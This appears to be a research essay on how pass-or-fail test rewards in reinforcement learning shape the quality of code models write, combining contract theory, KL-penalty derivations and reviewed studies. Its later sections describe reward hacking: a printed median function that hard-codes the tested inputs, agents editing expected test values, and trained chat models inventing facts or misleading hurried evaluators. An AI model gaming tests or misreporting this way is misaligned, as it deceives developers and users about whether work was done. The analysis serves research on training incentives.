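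Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) express this mathematically in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*. A model produces an output with several characteristics, $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and maximises its reward within a compute budget, $\sum_i x_i \le E$. Further constraints link the characteristics to represent the limits of the model's ability. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan compare these links to the substitutes and complements in Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model.

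Suppose the budget is 12 and the reward depends only on correctness, $x_1$. If the budget is the only constraint, the model produces 12 units of correctness and 0 units of clear structure, $x_2$. If it also can't produce more than two units of correctness for each unit of structure, so that $x_1 \le 2x_2$, it produces 8 units of correctness and 4 of structure. It produces the unrewarded structure because correctness depends on it.

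### Limited capacity

A network has a fixed number of parameters, and each update changes parameters that also affect other behaviour. If the network has little spare capacity, learning to pass harder tests could overwrite what it had learned about style, which would make the tasks substitutes. But passing tests and writing with good style probably require much of the same knowledge. A model that tracks what each variable holds is better able to name it well and to avoid bugs, and in that case the tasks are complements.

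Capacity is the weakest of the three candidates. An attempt doesn't use it up and the reward doesn't penalize its use, so any harm would be a side effect of the training updates, not the result of a trade-off between tasks. Such harm should also be worse in small models and extend to skills unrelated to code.

### Departure from the starting model

The KL penalty is the closest match to the agent's cost, because the training objective subtracts it from the reward. The penalty is zero at the starting model and grows as the trained model moves away from it, much as the contractor's cost is lowest at the amount of work he would do anyway.

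With this penalty, the two tasks are close to independent. It penalizes changes in how often programs pass separately from changes in the style of those that do, so raising the pass rate gives no reason to alter the style (the next section works this out for pass-or-fail rewards). The theory therefore predicts neglect. This prediction describes the ideal solution of the objective, but a real network can't adjust the probability of each program separately. In runs without the penalty, style can drift in either direction without being penalized.

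In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this with chat models. They trained models of one to two billion parameters against learned reward models that stood in for human preferences, and measured true quality with two larger reward models not used in training. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the training score was not matched by a gain in true quality. True quality levelled off rather than collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), quality ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties.

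Their results for particular faults are more useful here. The reward models gave about the same score whether or not an answer followed a user's wrong suggestion, and this fault was about as common after training as before. One reward model, however, scored invented details above honest uncertainty. Models trained against it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of probes, up from 83% and 95%. For code, it is therefore important to ask whether tests merely fail to penalize bad code or sometimes reward it, as they can when a program special-cases the tested inputs. These results come from small chat models with learned rewards, so they are only a loose guide to programs scored by tests.

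### Wang and Huang's theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a much stronger conclusion. (This is a different Wang.) They claim to prove that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. They present the result as an instance of the 1991 model and build it on five axioms, which they intend to be undeniable:

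1. Quality has at least two dimensions, $q_1, \dots, q_N$.
2. The evaluation covers only $K$ of them, with $K < N$.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite amount of effort to divide, $\sum_i e_i \le E$.
5. When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

The main theorem needs the first four assumptions. The principal values the dimensions at $W = \sum_i w_i q_i$, and each dimension depends only on its own effort, $q_i = g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximising $\sum_i \tilde w_i\, g_i(e_i)$, where an effective weight $\tilde w_i$ replaces the principal's weight $w_i$. The effective weight is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ for a dimension that the evaluation covers and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ for one that it leaves out.

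Here $r_i$ is the weight of dimension $i$ in the evaluation, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest follows the principal's own aims, which the agent has adopted.

By Proposition 1, the agent's division of effort differs from the one that would be best for the principal, and the principal is worse off. No uncovered dimension gets more effort than it would under the best division, and each gets strictly less when every dimension gets some effort under both divisions. The proof uses the ratio $\tilde w_i/w_i$, which equals $1-\lambda$ for every uncovered dimension and is higher for every covered one. Since all dimensions draw on one budget, effort moves to those with the higher ratios.

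In a simple example, passing tests and readability are the only two dimensions, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, $r_1 = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, an effort budget of 10 and $g(e) = \sqrt e$ for both. The effective weights are 1 and 0.5. With this $g$, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the agent puts 8 units of effort into passing tests and 2 into readability, whereas the best division is 5 and 5.

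Wang and Huang call the ratio the distortion index, $D_i = \tilde w_i/w_i$, and propose using it to predict before deployment which dimensions will get too little effort. In the example, the index is 1 for passing tests and 0.5 for readability. Their first corollary states that a covered dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index exceeds 1. The example contradicts this, because passing tests has an index of exactly 1 and still gets 8 units instead of 5. Even if $r_1$ drops to 0.8, which lowers the index to 0.9, passing tests gets 7.6 units. The corollary doesn't account for the effort that neglecting readability frees for everything else, which lowers the true cut-off below 1, to about 0.79 in the original example.

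For differentiable reward models, Wang and Huang suggest computing the reward weights automatically. A correctness-only reward leaves little to compute, because the weight on readability is zero by construction. The harder quantities to determine are $\lambda$ and the principal's own weights. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) implements a distortion index in software for inspecting reward models, but with a different formula. This index measures how poorly a set of probes covers each dimension, so it is high for neglected dimensions, where Wang and Huang's index would be low.

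### Weak points in the proof

The theorem assumes most of its conclusion. If the agent has a fixed budget of effort and each dimension has its own production function, any effort put into passing tests must be taken from something else. This is perfect substitution, the same assumption that made a bonus so destructive for the home contractor. The fourth axiom is hard to deny if it means only that computation is finite, but the proof also requires that the agent use all of its computation and that work on one dimension not improve another.

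Suppose we relax the second condition, so that each unit of effort on readability also helps pass tests half as much as a unit aimed directly at them, giving $q_1 = \sqrt{e_1 + 0.5e_2}$. The agent now spends 6.7 on readability instead of 2. The best amount rises to 10, so a shortfall remains. If the spillover is 0.75 rather than 0.5, the agent also spends 10 and the shortfall disappears. Wang and Huang concede that correlated dimensions weaken the effect, but argue that some under-investment remains as long as the correlation is imperfect.

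Proposition 1 also compares the trained model with an ideal, not with the starting model, so it doesn't distinguish neglect from degradation. If the starting model had $\lambda = 0$, meaning that it shared the principal's aims completely, training would cut effort on readability from 5 to 2, which is degradation. But a starting model that merely imitated ordinary code might already have spent 2. Training may also enlarge the budget by making the model more capable. With a budget of 30, the trained agent in the first example spends 6 on readability, more than the 5 that the ideal agent spent with a budget of 10.

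The fifth axiom supports a second proposition, about agents with many tools. If every pair of tools interacts, quality has at least 55 dimensions with 10 tools and at least 210 with 20. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 48% with 20. Wang and Huang argue that one number can control only one dimension of quality, so a single score for the finished work would not solve this problem even if it reflected all the interactions.

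That answer fails if the score equals the principal's objective. If the reward in the example is $q_1 + q_2$, it is still a single number, but its weights match the principal's, so the agent splits its effort 5 and 5. Wang and Huang have switched from counting the dimensions that affect the score to counting the numbers in the score. Tests leave readability uncontrolled because their results don't depend on it, and that would still be true if the developer received a separate number for every test.

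Wang and Huang report no experiment. For future work, they suggest controlled trials that vary the budget, the coverage and the number of tools. Their paper is best read as a precise account of what follows if passing tests and writing clean code are substitutes.

### Objectives that omit attributes

An earlier theorem relies on a similar assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about. A machine optimises an objective that includes only some of them. Only combinations $s$ with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ is strictly increasing in every attribute.

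Under their first theorem, if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute further and use the resulting slack in the constraints to raise an included one. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's overall utility falls without limit. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

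The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. In the best outcome, each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises these to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

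The model assumes the trade-off by making the constraint strictly increasing. Once the machine reaches the limit of what is possible, making an omitted attribute worse always allows a mentioned one to improve. For code, this would mean that worse variable names always allow more tests to pass. The tangled median function is a counterexample, since it is harder to read than the clean one but passes the same three tests. The assumption is more plausible for comments when an attempt is close to its token cap.

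Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing an incomplete objective can help the person. If the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and the objective weighs the mentioned ones as the person does, then each gain on the objective is a real gain. For code, this means training may neglect qualities the tests don't measure, such as readability, but doesn't make them worse. The KL penalty is a rough attempt at this, though it restrains changes in output probabilities rather than in readability itself.

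### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Neither theorem leaves much room for the habits a model already has. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) comes closer to accounting for them by comparing reward functions with contracts. Real contracts leave things out because nobody can foresee every case, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some conditions. Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, including that nobody knows how to teach a machine certain goals. Maintainability is currently one of these goals, because there is no known way to score it reliably.

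The paper applies the 1991 model directly. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but can't easily reward it for accommodating other drivers. The developer may then need to weaken the reward for speed so that an unreliable reward for accommodating others can have its full effect. The paper cautiously states that a focus on the measurable task "may degrade performance on the unmeasurable".

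Their main example is a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in the way, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks it, and she might feel guilty. Law and custom add these implied terms to her written contract. A robot that has the same reward but not the implied terms knocks the vase over.

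A language model falls between the two. It has learned human programmers' conventions along with their code, so it will often walk around the vase. But a correctness-only reward doesn't enforce these conventions, and the model has no employer to disappoint during training. Whether it keeps them depends on how the training updates affect them.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Wages drop out of the model because a reward in training is only a number that steers the updates, whereas a bonus costs an employer money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends the assumption that AI agents maximise payment minus cost, but admits that it partly conflates the agents with the companies that sell them. The requirement that a contract be attractive enough for the worker to accept also drops out, because a network in training can't decline.

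Risk aversion also drops out as a preference, because the training objective is an average with no penalty for uncertainty. The main results of Holmstrom and Milgrom hold without it. Noise still matters because it makes learning erratic. Wang and colleagues checked some of their chat models' answers during training and penalized those that scored above their true quality, keeping the expected penalty constant. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time without checks, 67.2% when 2% of answers were checked with large penalties, and 71.4% when 20% were checked with small ones. The researchers attribute part of the difference between the two checked runs to a few extreme penalties dominating the updates.

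The agent's fixed preferences are the hardest part of the incentive model to replace. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that human agents bring their own aims to a job, while a designer chooses an AI system's aims. They argue that a conflict of interest can still arise because the reward may differ from what the designer wants. Their argument assumes that the system pursues its reward, which a trained network need not do. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely, but it can only reinforce programs that the network already sometimes produces. If the network never writes a cleaner version of a program, no reward will make that version more common.

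Training also changes the model. If a factory withdraws a bonus, its workers still have the same preferences and can return to their old pace. A trained model keeps the habits it learned, even when nobody scores its programs in use. The 1991 incentive model treats the effort an agent supplies without pay as a constant, but each training update can change it. Wang and Huang defend their approach by arguing that the agent only has to behave as if it maximised some objective, which researchers could check by testing whether its choices are consistent under different budgets. Such a test could work on a finished model, but during training the objective that best describes the model's behaviour may be changing.

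## How a pass-or-fail reward selects among passing programs

The prediction that training with a KL penalty will neglect code quality follows from a short derivation for an idealised run. Real runs differ from this ideal in several ways, some of which can increase the share of tangled code among passing programs.

### The ideal case for one task

Take a single task. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model writes program $y$, and let $r(y)$ be 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Training with a KL penalty looks for new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

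$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the pass rate and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose that training can set the probability of each program freely, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one program to another can't raise the objective. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must therefore equal the same constant $k$ for every program:

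$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta=k$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This closed form is a standard result, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what it implies for pass-or-fail rewards.

With such a reward, the exponential has only two values: 1 for a failing program and $e^{1/\beta}$ for a passing one. If we divide the formula for one passing program by the formula for another, $e^{1/\beta}$ and $Z$ cancel:

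$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}$$

Training multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. Training should therefore neither improve nor worsen the quality of the code among passing programs. This prediction is derived from the objective's optimal solution, not observed in a trained model.

The table shows an invented task with three possible programs, each with a quality score out of 10. Setting $\beta$ to 0.36 makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about 16, which raises the pass rate from 20% to 80%.

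| Program | Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, passes | 8 | 12% | 48% |
| Tangled, passes | 3 | 8% | 32% |
| Fails | 5 | 80% | 20% |

The odds of clean to tangled code are 3 to 2 both before and after training, and the mean quality of passing code stays at 6. But the mean over all programs rises from 5.2 to 5.8, because passing code replaces failing code that scores 5. A researcher who scored every output would report that training had improved quality. If failing code scored 7 instead, the same researcher would report a decline. This matters in practice because Kadam's tests of techniques for improving code quality score every output, correct or not.

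Dymetman calls the limit of this solution, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the filtered model. It behaves like sampling programs from the starting model until one passes and keeping only that one. Among models that always pass, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Robeyns and Aitchison set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ equal to $e^{1000}$, so the ideal solution is practically the filtered model on any task that the starting model can sometimes solve.

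The argument also holds under two common variations. Partial credit changes the relative odds of failing programs, but all programs that pass every test still earn the same reward. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the gap in advantage between passing and failing programs varies from group to group, but every passing program in a group still gets the same advantage.

### Averages over several tasks

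Even in the ideal case, the average quality of passing code can fall when several tasks are pooled, because the pass rate rises by different amounts on different tasks. With $\beta$ at 0.36, a task that the starting model passes 50% of the time reaches about 94%, while one it passes 1% of the time reaches only about 14%. With a much smaller $\beta$, both approach 100%.

Suppose passing code scores 7 for quality on the easy task and 4 on the hard one, and the model attempts each equally often. Before training, nearly all passing programs come from the easy task, and their average quality is 6.9. If training raises both pass rates to 100%, half of the passing programs come from the hard task and the average falls to 5.5. The code for each task is as good as before, so a fair comparison has to hold the tasks fixed.

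### How little the penalty protects the mix

Without a KL penalty, the objective is just the pass rate. Dymetman points out that all models that pass every time then score the same. A model that always writes the tangled program scores as well as the filtered model, which keeps the original mix of passing programs.

A small penalty on KL divergence from the starting model breaks the tie only weakly. In the example above, the filtered model, which writes the clean program 60% of the time, has a divergence of about 1.61, while a model that always writes the tangled program has a divergence of about 2.53. With $\beta$ at 0.001, this difference lowers the second model's objective by about 0.0009, less than a thousandth of the reward for a single pass. Even a slight gain in reliability from the tangled program would outweigh it.

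A much stronger penalty can protect the mix, but it may also stop the model from learning the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports runs on a half-billion-parameter model with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.3. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, includes training on tests.) In the PantryPlan domain, $\beta = 0.3$ kept the variety of correct answers at 0.93 on the paper's scale, close to the starting model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts was correct 82.5% of the time. In the MathIR domain, the same penalty cut that success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training.

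The difference between the domains fits the formula. A penalty of 0.3 limits how far the model can raise its pass rate, and the limit matters most when the starting model rarely succeeds. Developers who want high scores on hard tasks therefore have a reason to use a weak penalty or none. The prediction of neglect is also least certain when the penalty is weak or absent.

### Common programs pull ahead

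As training raises the pass rate, it favours the passing programs that the model already writes most often, even though every passing program earns the same reward.

To see why, give each program $i$ an adjustable score $s_i$, and let the model turn these scores into probabilities in the usual way, with $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{s_i}$. If $P$ is the pass rate, its slope with respect to each score is

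$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-P)$$

A plain policy gradient method moves each score in proportion to this slope. For a passing program, the slope is $\pi_i(1-P)$, so the more common of two passing programs gets the larger increase in score. In the example, the slopes at the start are 0.096 for the clean program and 0.064 for the tangled one. The model samples the clean program more often, so that program is rewarded more often and becomes even more common.

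The next table shows this process without a KL penalty, with very small steps and sampling noise averaged out. Clean code starts out more common in the first row, and the second row swaps the two starting probabilities. Each cell gives the mean quality of passing code.

| More common at the start | Pass rate 20% | Pass rate 80% | Pass rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code (3 to 2) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
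| Tangled code (3 to 2) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

By the time the model passes 99% of the time, odds of 3 to 2 have grown to about 8.5 to 1. The clean program and the tangled one both pass the tests, yet training improves quality in the first row and degrades it in the second. GRPO's standardisation changes how fast this happens, but it does not change the path when groups are large and there is no clipping.

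When groups are small, chance also affects which passing programs are reinforced. A passing program with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups, the update raises the probability of the passing programs that did appear, so the rare one becomes less likely relative to them, however well written it is.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to concentrate on a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. This is compatible with Dymetman's flat objective, because all the ways of passing every time score equally, but gradient ascent reaches some more easily than others.

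To preserve variety, the paper divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. This removes the advantage of common outcomes and makes each outcome's final probability proportional to its reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, all passing outcomes would end up equally likely. If clean code started out more likely, as in the first row, this would lower the mean quality of passing code from 6 to 5.5.

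*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) says that collapse occurs when training concentrates a model's successful outputs on fewer kinds of solution than the starting model produced, so a higher pass rate alone doesn't count. The paper measures variety as the effective number of kinds, which is the exponential of the entropy. We can apply this to code quality by treating clean and tangled code as two kinds. In the example, the effective number then falls from 1.96 at the start to 1.40 at a pass rate of 99%. The fall is the same in both rows of the table, so a measure of collapse can show that the mix has changed but not whether the surviving code is good.

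### Programs that are easy to reproduce

The derivation also assumed that the model can represent any set of probabilities. A real network can't, and Dymetman argues that this limit, combined with a weak penalty, leads to the collapse that the penalty is meant to prevent. A network can reliably write one fixed program just by making each token likely after the ones before it. To keep hundreds of passing programs in their original proportions while excluding every failure, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the programs branch.

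Dymetman illustrates the problem with a toy experiment in which the "programs" are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the starting model produces a passing sequence about 35% of the time. Dymetman then trains a restricted model that chooses the third symbol by looking only at the second, so it can't check whether the third matches the first.

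With $\beta$ at 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six passing sequences that the trained model rarely produces. Dymetman also computed the restricted model closest to the filtered one by a different measure of divergence, and it passed only about 39% of the time. No model in this family could both keep the filtered model's mix of passing sequences and pass reliably.

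The surviving sequences are those the model can produce without mistakes. For code, this could favour familiar, conventional solutions, which are often readable. It could equally favour one rigid template that the model applies everywhere, even where a short expression would do. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and a three-symbol model is much simpler than a coding model. But the collapse doesn't depend entirely on the restriction, since gradient ascent still collapsed under a weak penalty when the trained model was flexible enough to represent the filtered model.

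### One network for every task

The analysis so far has assumed that training on one task does not affect another. But tasks share the network's parameters, so a habit that helps on some tasks can spread to others where it does not affect the test results.

Suppose that on hard tasks the starting model writes half of its programs in a tangled style, and that 30% of these pass, compared with 20% of the clean ones. The tangled programs might pass more often because the model makes fewer mistakes when it writes everything out in one long function. Tangled programs then make up 60% of the passing programs. In the ideal case, training removes the failures without changing that share, so the tangled share of all programs for these tasks rises from 50% to 60%.

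Now suppose the model carries this shift over to easy tasks, on which both styles always pass. Passing code for easy tasks goes from 50% to 60% tangled. Its quality has degraded, even though tangled code was never more likely to pass the tests on those tasks. The reward does nothing to reverse this, because the advantages are zero in a group where every program passes. If clean code had passed more often on hard tasks, the same process would have improved the code for easy tasks.

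Whether the reward favors tidy or untidy code depends on which passes more often on the tasks that the model still sometimes passes and sometimes fails. This is the distinction between substitutes and complements in a different form. A developer could measure whether tidiness helps on these tasks before any training, by comparing the pass rates of the starting model's cleaner and messier attempts. Special-casing can spread in the same way if it is how the model passes tasks that it can rarely solve.

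Evidence suggests that real training runs depart from the ideal case. The closed form raises the pass rate on every task that the starting model sometimes solves, so the chance that at least one of many attempts passes should also rise. Dymetman cites several studies in which this chance fell, sometimes below the starting model's level, while the success rate of single attempts improved. The model must therefore have become worse at some tasks it could previously solve. These studies concern correctness, so they show that training can discard solutions, but not whether the discarded ones were cleaner.

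### Length bias in GRPO

The version of GRPO that Robeyns and Aitchison use averages each program's contribution over its tokens, so each token in a longer program gets a smaller share of the advantage. In the earlier group, where two of eight programs pass, the advantage is 1.62 for each passing program and −0.54 for each failing one. Each token in a passing program therefore receives a push of 0.027 if the program has 60 tokens and 0.011 if it has 150. In a failing program, the penalty per token is 0.009 at 60 tokens and 0.0036 at 150.

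Short passing responses therefore get the strongest encouragement per token, and long failing ones get the weakest discouragement. Liu and colleagues, whom Kadam quotes, write that the bias "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)".

The effect of the division by length on passing code is unclear. It favours shorter passing responses, which would help the clean median function over the tangled one, but would also favour leaving out comments and checks on unusual inputs. The increase in length comes mainly from failing responses, and responses often include long reasoning before the code. Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

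### A comparison of speed before and after training

The most useful published comparison concerns how fast the code runs. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages. In each task, the model is given a working but slow program, the baseline, and must write a replacement that gives the same results and runs as fast as possible. The test set has 306 tasks from families that don't appear in training.

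The researchers trained separate copies of the model with different rewards. One copy received a reward only for passing the tests, another received one based on running time, and a third received the staged reward that gives the paper its name (reinforcement learning from performance feedback). The staged reward scores failed programs by how far they get, from −0.05 for producing no usable code to 0.10 for running with wrong output. Correct programs score at least 0.15, and more if they close the gap in speed between the baseline and an expert's version.

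| Model | Correct | Faster than baseline | Correct but not faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 (11.1%) | 25 (8.2%) | 9 of 34 (26.5%) |
| Correctness-only reward | 153 (50.0%) | 97 (31.7%) | 56 of 153 (36.6%) |
| Running-time reward | 116 (37.9%) | 97 (31.7%) | 19 of 116 (16.4%) |
| Staged reward | 167 (54.6%) | 142 (46.4%) | 25 of 167 (15.0%) |

Correctness-only training almost quadrupled the number of programs that beat the baseline, so the user gets more fast code overall. But the share of correct programs that were no faster than the baseline rose from 26.5% to 36.6%. Correct programs also closed less of the gap to the expert's version, about 58% after training compared with 73% before. These two figures come from dividing the paper's average efficiency score by the share of correct programs.

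The evidence for this apparent degradation is weak because the starting figure is based on only 34 programs. A 95% confidence interval for the share that were not faster runs from about 15% to 43%, and the figure after training is well within that range.

The set of solved tasks also changed. The starting model had failed at least 119 of the 153 tasks that the correctness-only model solved, mostly because its code didn't compile. Programs for these tasks may be harder to speed up. If the correctness-only model still solved all 34 tasks that the starting model had solved, with the same nine slow programs, then 47 of the 119 new solutions would be slow, or 39.5%. The overall share of slow programs would then rise exactly as it did, even with no decline on the original 34 tasks. Jing and colleagues compare the starting model with the staged-reward model task by task, but don't publish the same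 comparison for the correctness-only model.

The correctness-only reward could plausibly also have made things worse by encouraging the model to copy. The prompt shows the model the baseline program, and returning it almost unchanged is a safe way to pass, while a bold rewrite might be much faster but might also contain a bug. The reward therefore favors near-copies on tasks where rewrites often fail, and the habit could spread to tasks where the model could have rewritten the code safely. Jing and colleagues give no breakdown that would test this. Near-copies also make the measure noisy, because any improvement in the measured time, however small, counts as faster. Even for the staged reward, 27 of the 142 faster programs beat the baseline by less than 5%.

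The contrast between the trained models is more convincing. Under the staged reward, only 15.0% of correct programs were no faster, and the model solved slightly more tasks than the correctness-only model. The model could therefore write faster solutions, but the correctness-only reward didn't select them. This is good evidence that a test reward leaves possible improvements unmade, although each reward had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

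On a second benchmark, EffiBench-X, the researchers compared each trained model with the starting model only on problems that both had solved, a paired comparison that the main test lacks. The staged reward made programs 3.9% faster on average, and the running-time reward made them 1.1% faster. The published results omit the correctness-only model, whose result would help to distinguish neglect from degradation.

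Speed is also a poor proxy for readability. Code that exploits the layout of memory or divides work among processors is often harder to follow than a slower version of the same program. A model that stopped optimising for speed might well write more readable code.

### The missing comparison for readability

An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), did report less readable code after reinforcement learning. It used a standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward stands in for the judgement of human evaluators. On programming tasks, the trained model became better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check its work, but not better at solving the tasks.

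This result shows that readability can fall under reinforcement learning, but not how a pass-or-fail reward selects among passing programs, because many of the programs were wrong ones that evaluators accepted. A reward that stands in for hurried human judgement can also favour obscure code directly, because people miss more errors in code they can't follow. Automated tests don't favour tangled code in this way, because their results depend only on how the code runs.

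Later work has mostly tried to improve code quality by rewarding it, without first establishing what happens to quality when it isn't rewarded. For example, Robeyns and Aitchison trained models with and without a quality reward, but mainly compared the two trained models with each other. A higher score for one doesn't show whether the other's quality fell, stayed the same or improved during training. Their quality score also doesn't depend on whether the program passes.

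Researchers rarely look for side effects, according to Kadam's review. Of the 124 studies it includes that train models to write more maintainable, faster or more secure code, 114 also measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality that the training did not target. For example, a study that trained for security usually did not measure readability. Across all 628 studies in the review, including those that don't involve training, 70 measured an untargeted quality.

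The review excludes studies that measure quality only as correctness, so its count of 15 in 124 doesn't describe ordinary training on tests. The researchers it covers were already interested in some aspect of quality, and even they seldom checked the others. Kadam also found no study that measured how either length bias or the exploitation of tests during reinforcement learning affects code quality. Kadam's own reinforcement learning run doesn't fill the gap, because it rewarded programs for avoiding a static analyser's warnings as well as for passing tests.

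No published study appears to compare the readability of passing programs before and after correctness-only training. Such a comparison could exist in the appendix of a paper on another topic, but people on either side don't usually cite one. The claim that test rewards leave readability unchanged therefore rests on the derivation, while the claim that they reduce it rests on the ways the derivation can fail.

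The missing study could be small. It would need about 160 independent passing programs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in tangled code from 30% to 45% of passing programs, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if several programs came from the same task, because those tend to resemble each other. Repeating the training run with and without a KL penalty would show whether the penalty preserves the mix of tangled and readable programs. A developer who trains on tests already has both models and the tests, so most of the extra work would be judging readability.

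## Hard-coded answers and special cases for tests

A program can pass every test without attempting the task. The tests for the median function in the first section check three lists, and this version passes all of them:

```python
def median(values):
    if values == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if values == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
    return 7
```

The special-cased program is written around the tested lists instead of computing a median. It returns 7 for every list except those in the first two tests, which is right for `[7]`, the third test, and wrong for almost everything else. A correctness-only reward gives it 1.0, the same as the clean version. The program is also easy to read, with a cyclomatic complexity of 3, compared with 7 for the tangled but correct version.

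A wrong program can pass the tests without special-casing them. If the clean version began with `sorted(set(values))`, it would drop repeated numbers. It would still pass, because none of the three lists repeats a number, but for `[1, 1, 4]` it would return 2.5 instead of 1. This would be an ordinary bug in an honest attempt. A branch for unusual inputs can also be legitimate, for example if the task asks for `None` when the list is empty. A branch for `[4, 1, 3, 2]` is special-casing because that list appears only in the tests. Editing the tests is a separate problem, because an agent that changes an expected 2.5 to whatever its program returns has altered the measure without fixing the program.

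Some programs fall in between, such as one that solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) calls these heuristic solutions and counts them separately from reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways that defeat the purpose of the score. A heuristic solution might be the best a programmer can do in the time available, and whether researchers count it as reward hacking greatly affects the rates they report.

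### Faking the measured task

A model that writes working but hard-to-read code does the measured task and neglects the unmeasured one. A model that writes special cases for the tests only appears to do the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the state's tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Handing out answers teaches neither basic skills nor curiosity, whereas drilling basic skills at the expense of curiosity still teaches the skills.

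Holmstrom and Milgrom cover this case in the seventh footnote of their 1991 paper. They suppose that the agent can manipulate the performance measure and that doing so wastes resources. The principal should then set the reward to balance that waste against the genuine work the reward induces. They add that, for a suitable cost of manipulation, the best reward is the same as in their model with noisy signals. They omit the algebra, which is short.

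Let the signal be $x = t + m$, where $t$ is real work and $m$ is manipulation, and let manipulation cost the agent $\tfrac{k}{2}m^2$. With a reward of $a$ per unit of signal, the agent works until $C'(t) = a$ and manipulates until $km = a$, so $m = a/k$. Manipulation produces no benefit and costs $a^2/2k$, which leaves a joint surplus of

$$B(t) - C(t) - \frac{a^2}{2k}$$

In the original model, the last term was the charge for risk, $\tfrac{r}{2}a^2\sigma^2$. The two terms are equal when $1/k = r\sigma^2$, so a measure that is easy to fake calls for a weaker reward, just as a noisy one does. If each unit of real work is worth 1 and $t$ units cost $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2$, the best reward is $k/(k+1)$. With $k = 4$ that is 0.8, and a fifth of the measured output is fake. With $k = 1$ it is 0.5, and half is fake. If the principal ignored the manipulation when $k = 1$ and paid the full value of 1,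 they would get more real work, but the cost of the faking would reduce the surplus to zero.

The footnote only partly applies to training on tests. In the algebra above, the agent does some real work and adds some manipulation to it, but with a pass-or-fail test, a faked pass completely replaces an honest one. The cost of manipulation also has no direct counterpart in training, because listing three answers takes fewer tokens than solving most problems. Special-casing is limited at first because the starting model rarely does it, but each reward for a special-cased program makes the model more likely to write another.

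### Why hard tasks select for special-casing

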